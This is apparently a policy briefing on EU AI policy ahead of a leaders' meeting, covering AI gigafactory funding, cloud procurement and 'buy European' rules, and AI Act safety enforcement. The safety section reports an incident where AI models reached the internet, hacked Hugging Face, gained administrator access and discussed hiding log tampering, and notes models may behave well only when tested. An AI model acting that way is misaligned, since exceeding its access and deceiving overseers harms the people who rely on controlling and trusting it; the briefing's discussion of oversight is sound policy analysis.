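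Colossus, the computing centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, started up in 2024 with 100,000 H100 processors and had about 200,000 processors by early 2025. A large gigafactory would reach 100,000 about five years after Colossus did. All seven gigafactories together would open with 220,000, slightly more than Colossus had in early 2025. The Next Web reported that Meta was raising $13 billion (about €11 billion) for a single data centre in Texas. That is more than all the public money for the seven European sites.

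### Energy, customers and chips

Electricity can cost two or three times as much in the EU as in the United States and China, according to a Commission report that McNeil cites, but this difference is small compared with the cost of building a gigafactory. A site that draws 140 megawatts all year uses about 1.2 terawatt-hours. That electricity would cost about €123 million at an assumed €100 per megawatt-hour, and about €61 million at half that price. The difference is about 8% of the €800 million yearly cost of a €4 billion site that wears out in five years.

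Getting connected to the grid is harder, because new power lines and generating capacity take far longer to build than the data halls, according to analysts cited by Notebookcheck. Bidders must show that they have enough power, and one option is to build where it is already available. CRA, for instance, would expand a data centre that it is already building near Prague. But local people may not want to share their supply. Environmental groups and a trade union have set up a campaign to stop the site at Móra la Nova because of the water and energy it would use.

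The more serious objection is that there are too few customers. Tim Höttges, chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, said his company would take part only if industry and governments guaranteed demand. Public purchases are supposed to provide part of that guarantee. At an assumed price of €2 per processor-hour, €2 billion would buy a billion hours, or about 23% of what 100,000 processors can supply in five years. The owners would have to sell most of the rest to make money.

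Some bidders have found buyers. CRA has agreements with the Spanish company Multiverse Computing and the German company Polarise, which together want to take tens of megawatts. Under EuroHPC's June slides, large foreign cloud companies could also become main customers and run their own part of a site. That would fill the data halls but be at odds with the project's aim of reducing dependence on those companies.

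The sites will also depend on American chips, at least at first. The Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*. According to the June slides, operators must comply with American restrictions on how they use the chips. The Commission argues that steady demand from the gigafactories will encourage European chip design, as ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reported. One group of bidders, ÆTHER, plans to use processors from the European designers Axelera and SiPearl (ServerNews' *Европейские ИИ-гигафабрики ÆTHER получат суверенные чипы Axelera и SiPearl* (2026)), but developers who can rent Nvidia chips elsewhere will want a good reason to switch.

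Arthur Mensch of Mistral, who later addressed the leaders in Dublin, complained instead that the programme was "thought at a national level, which is completely stupid", and wanted a much larger, European one. The rules do allow sites in several countries to bid together, as the Nordic and Baltic companies plan to, but each government's money is tied to its own territory. Putting seven sites in at least seven countries is a good way to win governments' support, but a company trying to train the best possible model would probably not spread €30 billion that way.

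### What the leaders could unblock

EuroHPC will choose the winners without the leaders' involvement, but the leaders control the national money. A government that wants to host a medium-sized site needs to find about €100 million for the first phase, a small sum for any of the five concerned. It must commit the money before the Alden Biesen meeting, and by 24 December if the six-week rule still applies.

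The second phase is more clearly a matter for the leaders, because the missing €4 billion has to come from the long-term budget. That is only about a quarter of 1% of the €1.58 trillion that Costa proposed in November, and nobody seems to be holding up the budget because of it. The money is delayed by disagreements about farms, regions and the total size of the budget. On 5 February the leaders could agree informally to protect it whatever the budget's final size. This would give bidders and their banks some reassurance, but only a budget deal would make the commitment official.

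The leaders could also promise public customers for the sites. If several governments said how much computing their hospitals, universities and ministries would buy from 2028, Höttges and others could judge whether a site would be profitable. Governments could make such promises without an EU law or the agreement of all 27 countries. But the promises would come a day too late to influence the bids for the medium-sized sites, unless EuroHPC moves the deadline again.

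## Dependence on foreign suppliers and the dispute over buying European

According to the steering note for the Dublin meeting, Europe relies on outside suppliers for key parts of AI, from chips to finished models. Costa said afterwards that Europe needed to reduce its critical dependencies, Xinhua reported. The leaders broadly agree on that aim, but not on whether governments should favour European companies when they buy technology. A proposed law now before Parliament and the ministers would require governments to do so to a limited extent.

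### What Europe buys abroad

The best figures are for cloud computing, in which customers rent computers and software over the internet. According to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), EU providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. Three companies from outside the EU hold more than 70%. The proposal does not name them, but they are almost certainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

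Europe is also weak in models and chips. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors cited a Commission estimate that the EU had 9.8% of the global chip value chain in 2022 and would reach only 11.7% by 2030, against a target of 20%.

The EU spends €264 billion a year on American proprietary IT products and services, according to a Commission strategy quoted in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (Inside Global Tech, 2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington. Two years of that spending would exceed von der Leyen's €500 billion estimate for AI, which helps explain why European technology companies want contracts as well as grants.

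Europe would feel the loss of some of these supplies sooner than others. If the United States stopped chip sales, the processors already in European data centres would keep working, and the damage would build up over several years as they became outdated. A cloud service, or a model that runs on its American developer's computers, could stop the day it was cut off. But a model that a European company has downloaded and runs on its own machines would keep working.

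Europe has some leverage of its own because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. That gives other countries a reason not to cut Europe off, but it would not help a hospital whose records system had just gone down.

### American and Chinese restrictions

On 30 November, NewsIreland.EU linked the EU's fear of being locked out to President Trump's restrictions on foreign access to advanced models and China's proposed export controls. Von der Leyen warned that if Europe had to rely on foreign AI, "our progress will be at the mercy of others".

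NewsIreland.EU does not give the terms of the American restrictions or say which models and countries they cover, so it is unclear whether EU users have lost access to anything.

An earlier American rule shows how such limits could divide the EU. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most powerful closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Ten EU countries, including France, Germany and Ireland, could buy chips fairly freely, while the other 17, including Poland and Greece, faced caps. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before most of it was due to apply.

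China's terms are clearer. On 16 October 2026, it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, for example on a customer's servers in Germany. The draft does not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and it exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers.

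Most EU users of Chinese AI would therefore notice little at first, but access to later models is at risk. Many European developers build on Chinese models that they can download for free, and new open-source exports would need a licence, although through a simplified procedure. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

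The Chinese draft gives Europe a reason to worry about future supply, but it is not evidence that supply has been cut off. The American restrictions could matter more because Europe buys much more from American companies.

### Macron's case and the other governments

After the Dublin meeting, Macron wrote on X that if Europe wants its companies to grow at home, it should also give them their first large contracts there, trend.at reported. Unlike a grant, which provides only money, a first large contract also gives a young company experience and a customer it can name to the next buyer.

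Macron has argued for this for some time. At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025, he called for European preference to become a "guiding principle, starting with public procurement" (purchases by governments and other public bodies), according to Daily Sabah. Science|Business reported his complaint that China buys only Chinese products and the United States prefers American suppliers, while Europe in practice prefers foreign ones. He also asked large companies to adopt a European product where there is an "existing, competitive" one, though there may be none for the most advanced models.

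He has allies in business and in the Commission. Stéphane Séjourné, a Commission vice-president, started an appeal for a European preference, and about 1,200 business leaders signed it, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *DIGITAL SME co-signs urgent call for European preference in public procurement*. The signatories want European public money to support European production and jobs wherever it is spent. Many of them would presumably gain from such a rule.

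Ireland's government is the most exposed on the other side of the dispute because the country hosts many American technology headquarters. NewsIreland.EU reported that its AI minister, Niamh Smyth, said in 2025 that Europe could shape its digital future while "remaining open to international cooperation and the trusted partners" behind its past success. She did not name the partners, but for Ireland they must include the United States.

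Germany is somewhere between the two. At the Berlin summit it set up a task force with France to define a European digital service and develop indicators of sovereignty, according to Digital Watch's *Europe ramps up bid for digital independence*. Such a service is hard to define. Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German company SAP, offers German public authorities a cloud built on Microsoft's technology, and the two governments could easily disagree about whether it counts as European.

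The Nordic and Baltic countries are generally more cautious. Sweden, Finland, Estonia and Latvia were among the governments that urged the Commission in late 2025 to be careful with any European preference. They trade a great deal for their size and fear higher costs and less access to the best technology. Their appeal is only a rough guide to how they will vote, because it came before the cloud proposal and concerned industry in general. Caution about a legal preference also does not stop countries in the region from changing suppliers. Denmark's digital ministry, for example, announced in June 2025 that it would replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source alternative.

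*Delivering Europe's Technological Sovereignty*, from the EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and civil society groups, describes an event where participants looked for a compromise. They favoured control over critical infrastructure and openness where it still brings an economic or strategic advantage. Most governments could accept that position, but it is difficult to decide which systems are critical.

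### The Paris meeting of 2 December

Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, hosted European leaders and company heads at the Élysée Palace on 2 December. The French and Dutch governments had prepared for the meeting in September, when *Franco-Dutch tech dialogue* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) called for cooperation between companies and "willing countries", a group that does not have to wait for all 27 EU governments.

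Élysée's *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026) lists eight participating companies, known as the Tech Creators: Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. They pledged to speed up AI development in Europe with projects that could generate up to €150 billion a year, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026). That figure is an upper limit and may be optimistic, since companies rarely underestimate their own projects. In return, large firms wanted faster bureaucracy and more resources for technological infrastructure, as González (2026) reported for RTVE in *Europa reivindica su papel en la inteligencia artificial*.

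The most concrete result was a new research laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland started it with the Commission, according to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). The laboratory will be non-profit, publish its work openly and research AI beyond large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. The founders describe its projects as too long-term for venture capital and too demanding for university laboratories.

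EFAI will start with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chip maker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the Schwarz Group, have committed €800 million over five years. That is €160 million a year, about what Amazon planned to invest every eight hours in 2026. A research laboratory doesn't need Amazon's data centres, but it has to compete with American companies for researchers.

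The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million processor-hours of public computing a year:

100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 11,400 processors running non-stop

A medium-sized gigafactory would open with more than twice that number. At an assumed €2 an hour, the computing would be worth €200 million a year, more than the private money. That much computing is substantial for research but small for training a leading commercial model.

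EFAI does little to meet Macron's main request, because it is a laboratory, not a customer. The eight companies may help more, since Airbus, BMW and Siemens are the kind of buyers Mistral needs and can choose a European supplier without a new law. Public buyers are harder to steer, because EU procurement rules and trade agreements limit how far they can favour a supplier for its nationality.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

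The Commission's proposal of 3 June would change those procurement rules by setting four levels of protection for cloud services that public bodies buy and by requiring buyers to give some credit for a bidder's contribution to the European technology industry.

The table follows Covington's description of the levels. The last column applies those conditions to a provider with an American owner.

| Level | When a public buyer would need it | Main conditions | Could an American-owned provider qualify? |
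|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost always | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU; no duty to report unexploited security flaws to a foreign government | Yes, if it can guarantee the second condition |
| 2 | If a risk assessment requires it | All operating staff in the EU; an EU security certificate; safeguards against foreign access to data, sanctions and trade controls | Perhaps, with difficulty |
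| 3 | If a risk assessment requires it | EU ownership and control, or an owner from a country the Commission has recognised | Only if the Commission recognises the United States |
| 4 | If a risk assessment requires it | EU ownership without exceptions; effective control over all software | No |

Level 1 would suit the large American companies fairly well, since they already run data centres in the EU. Nobody could fully meet level 2 today, because the EU has not yet adopted the certification scheme for cloud services.

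Recognition for level 3 would be difficult for the United States. To qualify, a country must have an EU decision that it protects personal data adequately, keep its market open to EU cloud providers and be unable to force its companies to disrupt a service. The United States has such a decision for companies that join a special framework. But American sanctions law lets the president forbid companies to serve particular foreigners, which is the power the last condition is meant to exclude. Britain and Japan also have EU decisions on data protection and might find recognition easier.

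National governments would decide which services need the higher levels, which are for those that help to preserve public order in areas such as energy, healthcare, transport, water, policing and defence. Governments would carry out the risk assessments with guidance from the Commission, which would also keep a central register of approved services, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. France could therefore require level 3 for hospital records while Ireland required only level 2. The Commission could later set the level for some public activities, and could also require private companies in certain essential sectors to make similar assessments.

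The second change covers AI services as well as cloud computing. Buyers would have to consider, for example, whether a bidder uses technology developed in the EU or hardware designed or made there. This "Union added value" must be "ancillary and not decisive", and the proposal's explanatory text suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120.

Critics attack the proposal from both sides. Peters (2026) called it discriminatory in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, a statement for a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for the think tank Open Future, Irion (2026) and her co-author Zuzanna Warso found it more likely to preserve the status quo, partly because they consider the public-order test too narrow.

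Irion and Warso are probably right about the first few years. Most everyday public services would need only level 1, and governments that like their American suppliers would do the risk assessments. But the trade association has a point about fragmentation, because a provider could face different requirements for the same service in 27 countries. That would hurt small European providers too, perhaps more than Amazon, which can afford the lawyers. *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, by the Belgian law firm Eubelius, also warns that the proposal adds to an already complex patchwork of procurement rules.

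European telecoms companies are more positive. Their association, Connect Europe (2026), welcomed common sovereignty criteria and the use of public-sector demand, but asked for "proportionate" requirements. It also worries that a few large companies could crowd out smaller projects in the special zones where data centres would get permits within 12 months. The Commission's plan to reduce dependence on the largest cloud companies might then help those same companies build more data centres.

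The proposal has to go through the ordinary legislative procedure, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*. In November, some members of Parliament were pushing to reduce dependence on foreign cloud providers, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). As of 6 December, there is no sign that either Parliament or the Council has adopted its negotiating position.

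The ministers would reach a position in early January 2027 if they moved as fast as they did on EU Inc., or in January 2028 at the pace of the AI Act. The later date is probably too pessimistic, but negotiations with Parliament and the national risk assessments would still have to follow. Public buyers are therefore unlikely to require level 3 before 2028.

### Price, quality, security and retaliation

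A preference can cost more than the phrase "ancillary and not decisive" suggests. Suppose a ministry gives 60 points for price, 45 for quality and 15 for European added value. The cheapest bid gets all 60 price points, and a dearer one gets fewer in proportion. An American company bids €10 million and a European one €12.5 million, with equal quality. The European company gets the full 15 points for added value and the American one gets 3:

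American bid: 60 + 3 = 63, plus quality

European bid: 60 × (10 ÷ 12.5) + 15 = 63, plus quality

The bids tie, so the preference has offset a 25% price difference. The numbers are invented, and a ministry could give added value fewer points, but 15 points could easily decide a close contest. Supporters would answer that a European provider with more customers could lower its prices over time. That can happen in cloud computing, where large providers spread their costs over many users, but a protected company also has less reason to cut its costs.

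Quality matters more for AI models than for storage. A tax office may notice little difference if it moves its files to a European data centre, but a hospital that replaces a leading American model with a weaker European one could miss diagnoses. Macron's condition that the European product be "competitive" would prevent this if buyers took it seriously. It would also mean that a preference for European products helped least in the areas where Europe is furthest behind.

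The strongest argument for buying European is security. American law can require American companies to hand over data they control, even when they store it in Europe. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's approval. American suppliers could also cut off service suddenly. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after American sanctions. Microsoft said it had not stopped its services to the court.

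Switching to a European-owned provider removes only part of the risk. The new provider would probably still use American chips and perhaps American software, and it could have worse defences against hackers than Microsoft. Moving a large system is also risky in itself. The case for switching is therefore good for services that must keep running in a crisis, such as hospital records and border control, and fairly weak for a ministry's newsletter. The four levels roughly follow this logic.

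The United States may well retaliate. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies over the EU's digital rules. It named Mistral, SAP and Siemens, three of the eight companies that later met in Paris. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) describes growing American pressure on the EU to weaken those rules, and reports that most of the proposal's critics come from outside the EU.

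The legal risk is smaller, as long as the EU keeps the preference narrow. The EU and the United States have both signed the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement, which opens many public contracts to each other's companies but allows exceptions for security and public order. Those exceptions are probably why the Commission chose the public-order test that Irion and Warso dislike. A broader test would help more European companies but would be harder to defend in a trade dispute.

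### What the leaders could settle in February

The leaders could do the most good at Alden Biesen by agreeing on who counts as a trusted partner. Ministers are already stuck on a similar question in the talks on "Made in Europe" rules. For cloud services, the leaders could at least agree whether the exception at level 3 is meant only for countries such as Britain and Japan, or whether the United States should also be able to qualify. The Commission would make the legal decision after the law took effect, but ministers could take the leaders' answer into account when writing the conditions.

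The leaders could also agree on a short list of public services that no foreign government should be able to switch off. Doing so before the national risk assessments begin would make them more consistent. Each leader could then have their own country's contracts for those services checked, which needs no EU law. More governments could also ask to join EFAI.

The levels, the 15 points and any duty on private companies need approval from Parliament and the ministers. The leaders could set a deadline for that approval in their formal conclusions in March. Ireland might accept a deadline more readily than a commitment to buy European.

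At least four governments, representing more than 35% of the EU's population, would be needed to block the law in the Council of Ministers. The nine that resisted a "buy European" clause before the 2026 retreat mostly represent small countries and would fall well short of that population share. They could reach it with Germany and a few others, so Germany's definition of a European digital service may matter more than what Macron and Smyth say on 5 February.

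## AI safety, EU rules and international agreements

In Dublin, Geoffrey Hinton warned the leaders about what could happen if people lose control of AI. The EU already has safety rules for the most capable models, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break them. It does not appear to have fined anyone yet. In September von der Leyen called for slower development of the most advanced models, but it is unclear what has come of that.

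### Hinton's warning and Costa's answer

The second part of the leaders' agenda covered AI's risks, safety and security, and what Europe could contribute to international cooperation on advanced AI, according to *Europe's AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit* (Carolan, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about such risks.

Before the meeting, Hinton said he had been telling people that AI would become smarter than humans, perhaps within ten years. Then he went to lectures by Paul Christiano, the American researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, and heard that it might happen within 18 months. Hinton found this frightening and planned to tell the leaders, Sanganee reported in *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (2026). Eighteen months from the Dublin meeting would be May 2028.

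The headline on Sanganee's article, that AI will kill us in three years, goes well beyond the article's quotes from Hinton. He was talking about when AI might overtake people, and he said "perhaps" both times. *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’* (Burne, 2026), published the next day, also had a conditional headline, that humanity could be "toast" if it cannot control AI.

Christiano's main example is an incident in which OpenAI models got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Sanganee, the models gained administrator access and discussed how to convince people that they had not tampered with the logs. The incident is good evidence that current models can get past safeguards and try to hide it, but much weaker evidence for the 18-month forecast of how fast their abilities will grow. A prime minister could reject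 the forecast and still want stricter security tests.

Costa answered that public trust requires clear oversight of risks. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had made a similar point in October, saying that hacking and "rogue AI" incidents undermine trust, according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026).

The figures for business use only partly support this argument. Eurostat's measure of use rose quickly in 2025, before most of the AI Act's duties applied, so weak oversight did not hold companies back much. The argument is stronger for hospitals and public services, where people often cannot choose another provider and one serious accident could end a project.

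### What the AI Act requires of the most capable models

Most duties under the AI Act depend on what a system is for. The Act bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and classes others, such as sorting job applications, as high-risk. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks and have separate rules.

Since 2 August 2025, developers who put a new general-purpose model on the EU market have had to keep technical documentation, provide information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that were on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

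Stricter rules cover models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A medium-sized gigafactory would open with 25,000 processors. If each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a realistic rate for an H100, they would reach the threshold in under two weeks:

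10²⁵ ÷ (25,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 12 days

This is a low threshold for a leading developer in 2026. The Commission can change it without a new law unless Parliament or the ministers object.

Developers of models with systemic risk must also:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the serious risks it creates
- report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay
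- protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and hacking

A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. Companies that sign it agree to examine four dangers in particular: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

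The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises these models. National authorities handle most other parts of the Act. The Commission can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or take it off the EU market.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could pay up to €1.2 billion. Losing the EU market would cost it more than that each year if the EU accounted for more than 3% of its sales.

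Most of the duties apply only when a developer puts the model on the EU market. A company that uses a new model only in its own laboratory, for example to help design the next one, may largely escape them. This gap matters a great deal for Hinton's warning. It also makes it hard to tell from outside whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

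The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amendment the leaders had asked for in March, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine their developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
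| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A practical reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. The omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning apps that create fake nude images of real people. The ban took effect on 2 December.

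Carolan reports that critics see the EU's wider programme of digital simplification, which also changes data protection law, as favouring business and weakening human rights protections. Because of the delay, an employer who uses software to reject job applicants will not have to meet the Act's requirement for human oversight until December 2027, although data protection law already gives applicants some rights.

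The delay has little to do with the dangers Hinton described, which come from the most capable models. The EU has kept its rules for those models on schedule.

### Enforcement against model developers

By 6 December the Commission had held the power to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months. It does not appear to have fined any of them under the AI Act or taken a model off the market. It may have asked companies for documents without announcing it.

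The best-known EU case about an AI model falls under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images that users had made with Grok, xAI's chatbot.

The largest platforms had to comply with the Digital Services Act from August 2023, and the Commission imposed its first fine under that law, €120 million on X, in December 2025. At the same pace, the first AI Act fine on a model developer would come in about December 2028. By then the company would probably have replaced the model several times, so the AI Office's power to order changes quickly matters more than the fine.

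### Von der Leyen's call to "pace the frontier"

On 16 September, in her annual speech to Parliament, von der Leyen called for Europe to "pace the frontier". The frontier is the industry's term for the most advanced models. According to *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026), she warned that these models could enable hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and that models able to improve themselves were a growing danger. She said company heads had told her that "it is time to slow down on the self-recursive models", and she added that politicians should be as clear as the people developing the technology.

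Von der Leyen announced plans to bring the leading American AI laboratories together to discuss the risks. She also wanted to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and other partners on AI security, early warning, and the evaluation and verification of models. Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) also highlighted this pledge. Evaluation means testing what a model can do. Verification could mean checking that a developer has kept a promise, and any agreement to slow down would depend on such checks.

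Soares and Jahangir give no date for the talks with the laboratories. As of 6 December, it is unclear whether the talks have taken place, and no result is known.

The companies have since been more specific than she was. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed that laboratories agree on evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

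Soares and Jahangir reported that Cori Crider, who directs the Future of Tech Institute, disliked hearing von der Leyen copy Amodei's "pace the frontier" rhetoric "almost wholesale". A regulator should be wary of borrowing a slogan from a company it regulates, because the company may define its own pace as the safe one. The company's warning could still be right, but independent tests would be a better basis for policy than company heads' statements, whatever their interests.

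If the talks take place, competition law will limit what the laboratories can agree to. They can discuss risks freely, but Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that limit "technical development", unless consumers share in the benefits and the agreement meets other conditions. The Commission enforces this rule, so it could tell the laboratories in advance what kind of joint slowdown it would accept.

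### Stronger limits

Risto Uuk, head of European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, welcomed von der Leyen's directness. But he told Soares and Jahangir that three things were still missing: clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and an answer to what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system remained under meaningful human control.

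The AI Act already provides part of this, since the Commission can appoint independent experts and take a model off the market, but it does not have to do either. The Act also bans certain uses of AI rather than levels of ability. A red line would be a rule set in advance, for example that no company may sell a model that can copy itself to other computers and resist attempts to shut it down. Developers could plan for it, and officials would not have to invent a rule during a crisis.

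It is difficult to measure whether a model has crossed a red line, because it may behave well in a test and badly elsewhere, particularly if it can detect that it is being tested. A red line would therefore need a rule for doubtful cases. Under Uuk's wording, the developer would have to show that the system is under control. That would be safer than requiring the AI Office to prove that it is dangerous, but it would keep some harmless models off the market.

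Soares and Jahangir report that American officials and some technology executives objected in September that a slowdown would help China. The objection is serious if only American companies slow down, but weaker if an agreement includes China and each side can check what the other is doing. It also assumes that whoever builds the most powerful system first will be able to control it, which Hinton doubts.

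Some European leaders already support more oversight. Micheál Martin, who hosted the Dublin meeting, endorsed a joint declaration at the United Nations in September that called for greater oversight of advanced models, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands* (2026). In October his government launched a "Dublin Declaration", which it described as a shared vision for "trusted, safe and sovereign AI across Europe" (Carolan, *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland’s Big AI Branding Bash*, 2026). Carolan noted the following month that industry speakers dominated the launch conference and that no civil society group was on the agenda.

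### Lighter rules

In July 2025 more than 40 heads of European companies, including Arthur Mensch of Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act's main duties for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were putting European companies at a disadvantage. That September, Mario Draghi called for a pause in some of the high-risk rules. The omnibus has since included much of what they wanted on high-risk systems, and Snabe's November blueprint again recommends simpler rules.

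Companies' complaints about the rules for high-risk systems were reasonable. A small manufacturer could hardly follow technical standards that did not exist yet, and half the firms in the autumn Eurobarometer poll cited legal uncertainty as a barrier to AI. But repeated changes to the law add to that uncertainty and put companies that prepared on time at a disadvantage.

Soares and Jahangir reported that Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, criticised von der Leyen for praising guardrails in her speech while the Commission had "teamed up with the tech industry to deregulate the digital rulebook". The postponement of the rules for high-risk systems supports his criticism, though "deregulate" is a strong word for a delay.

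The case for lighter rules is weaker for the most capable models. Very few companies train them, and most of those are American or Chinese. A bakery that uses a chatbot has none of the developer's duties, but it benefits from them because it could not test the model itself. Mistral has more reason to complain, because it must meet the same rules as rivals with far more money.

### Whether the EU can influence American and Chinese developers

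Members of the European Parliament gave von der Leyen's proposal a mixed response, and sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026).

The EU's main influence over American AI developers comes from its market of about 450 million people. They signed the code of practice because they want to sell in Europe, and testing a model for one market often covers the others. But companies can also withhold their models from the EU, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024, citing uncertainty about the rules. The United States also restricts foreign access to some advanced models, so Europeans could lose access whatever the EU decides.

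Chinese companies are harder for the EU to regulate. None was among the code's first signatories, and many publish their models for anyone to download. The EU can fine such a company if it does business in Europe, but it cannot remove a model from the computers of people who have already downloaded it.

Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, told Soares and Jahangir that Europe needs enough technical depth in models and hardware to keep an advantage in applied AI, but does not need to win the race to build the largest models. Supervision also requires technical depth, because an AI Office that cannot run difficult tests itself has to rely on the developer's results.

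The EU can influence how companies test and sell their models much more than how fast they train new ones. A slowdown would need the agreement of the American and Chinese governments, or at least of the leading companies. Europe would also have to persuade them that its motives were good, since a pause would give its own developers time to catch up.

### The international forums

Before naming the G7, the G20 and the United Nations in Dublin, Costa told the UN General Assembly in September that the AI industry "cannot be regulated by a few major global companies" and that the UN should play a central role in setting standards, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026). One of the initiatives he mentioned was the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in 2025. It brings together almost every country,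 including China, but covers only non-military AI and cannot adopt binding rules. The EU has no vote in the General Assembly, although its 27 members do.

The G7 is smaller and produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. China is not a member, and the United States takes over the chair in 2027. The G20 includes China, and Britain, one of von der Leyen's chosen partners, chairs it in 2027. The G20 is therefore the more promising of the two for discussing limits.

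American support is doubtful. In September 2025 a senior White House official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected global governance of AI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, neither the United States nor Britain signed a non-binding declaration that China accepted.

The EU has also signed a binding treaty, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty does not limit how capable models may become, and governments can choose how to apply it to private companies.

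Working with Britain and Canada on tests would be easier than any of this. The EU, Britain and Canada already belong to an international network of public bodies that test AI, and they could share methods and results without a treaty. Sharing would not slow anyone down, but a developer would find it harder to dismiss a dangerous result that three authorities had found separately.

### Safety decisions that could come to the leaders in February

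As of 6 December, no formal proposal exists for most of the possible decisions, and other bodies would have to carry out all of them.

| Possible decision | Who would take it | Who has proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint work on testing models with Canada, Britain and others | Commission | Von der Leyen, in September |
| Mandate to negotiate a treaty on advanced AI | Ministers, on the Commission's recommendation | Apparently nobody |
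| More staff for the AI Office | Commission, within the EU budget | Apparently nobody, for this meeting |
| Red lines in the AI Act | Parliament and the ministers | Uuk, from outside the institutions |
| Further simplification of the AI Act | Parliament and the ministers | Snabe, who asks for simpler rules in general |
| Limits on children's use of AI chatbots | Parliament and the ministers | Von der Leyen, in September |

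The leaders could ask for a treaty mandate, but the ministers would have to grant it. The ministers granted one for the Council of Europe convention in November 2022, and the EU signed that treaty 22 months later. If they granted a new mandate in March 2027 and the process took as long, the EU would sign in January 2029, eight months after the 18-month period that worried Hinton ended. The convention talks were also easier because nobody had to agree to stop building anything.

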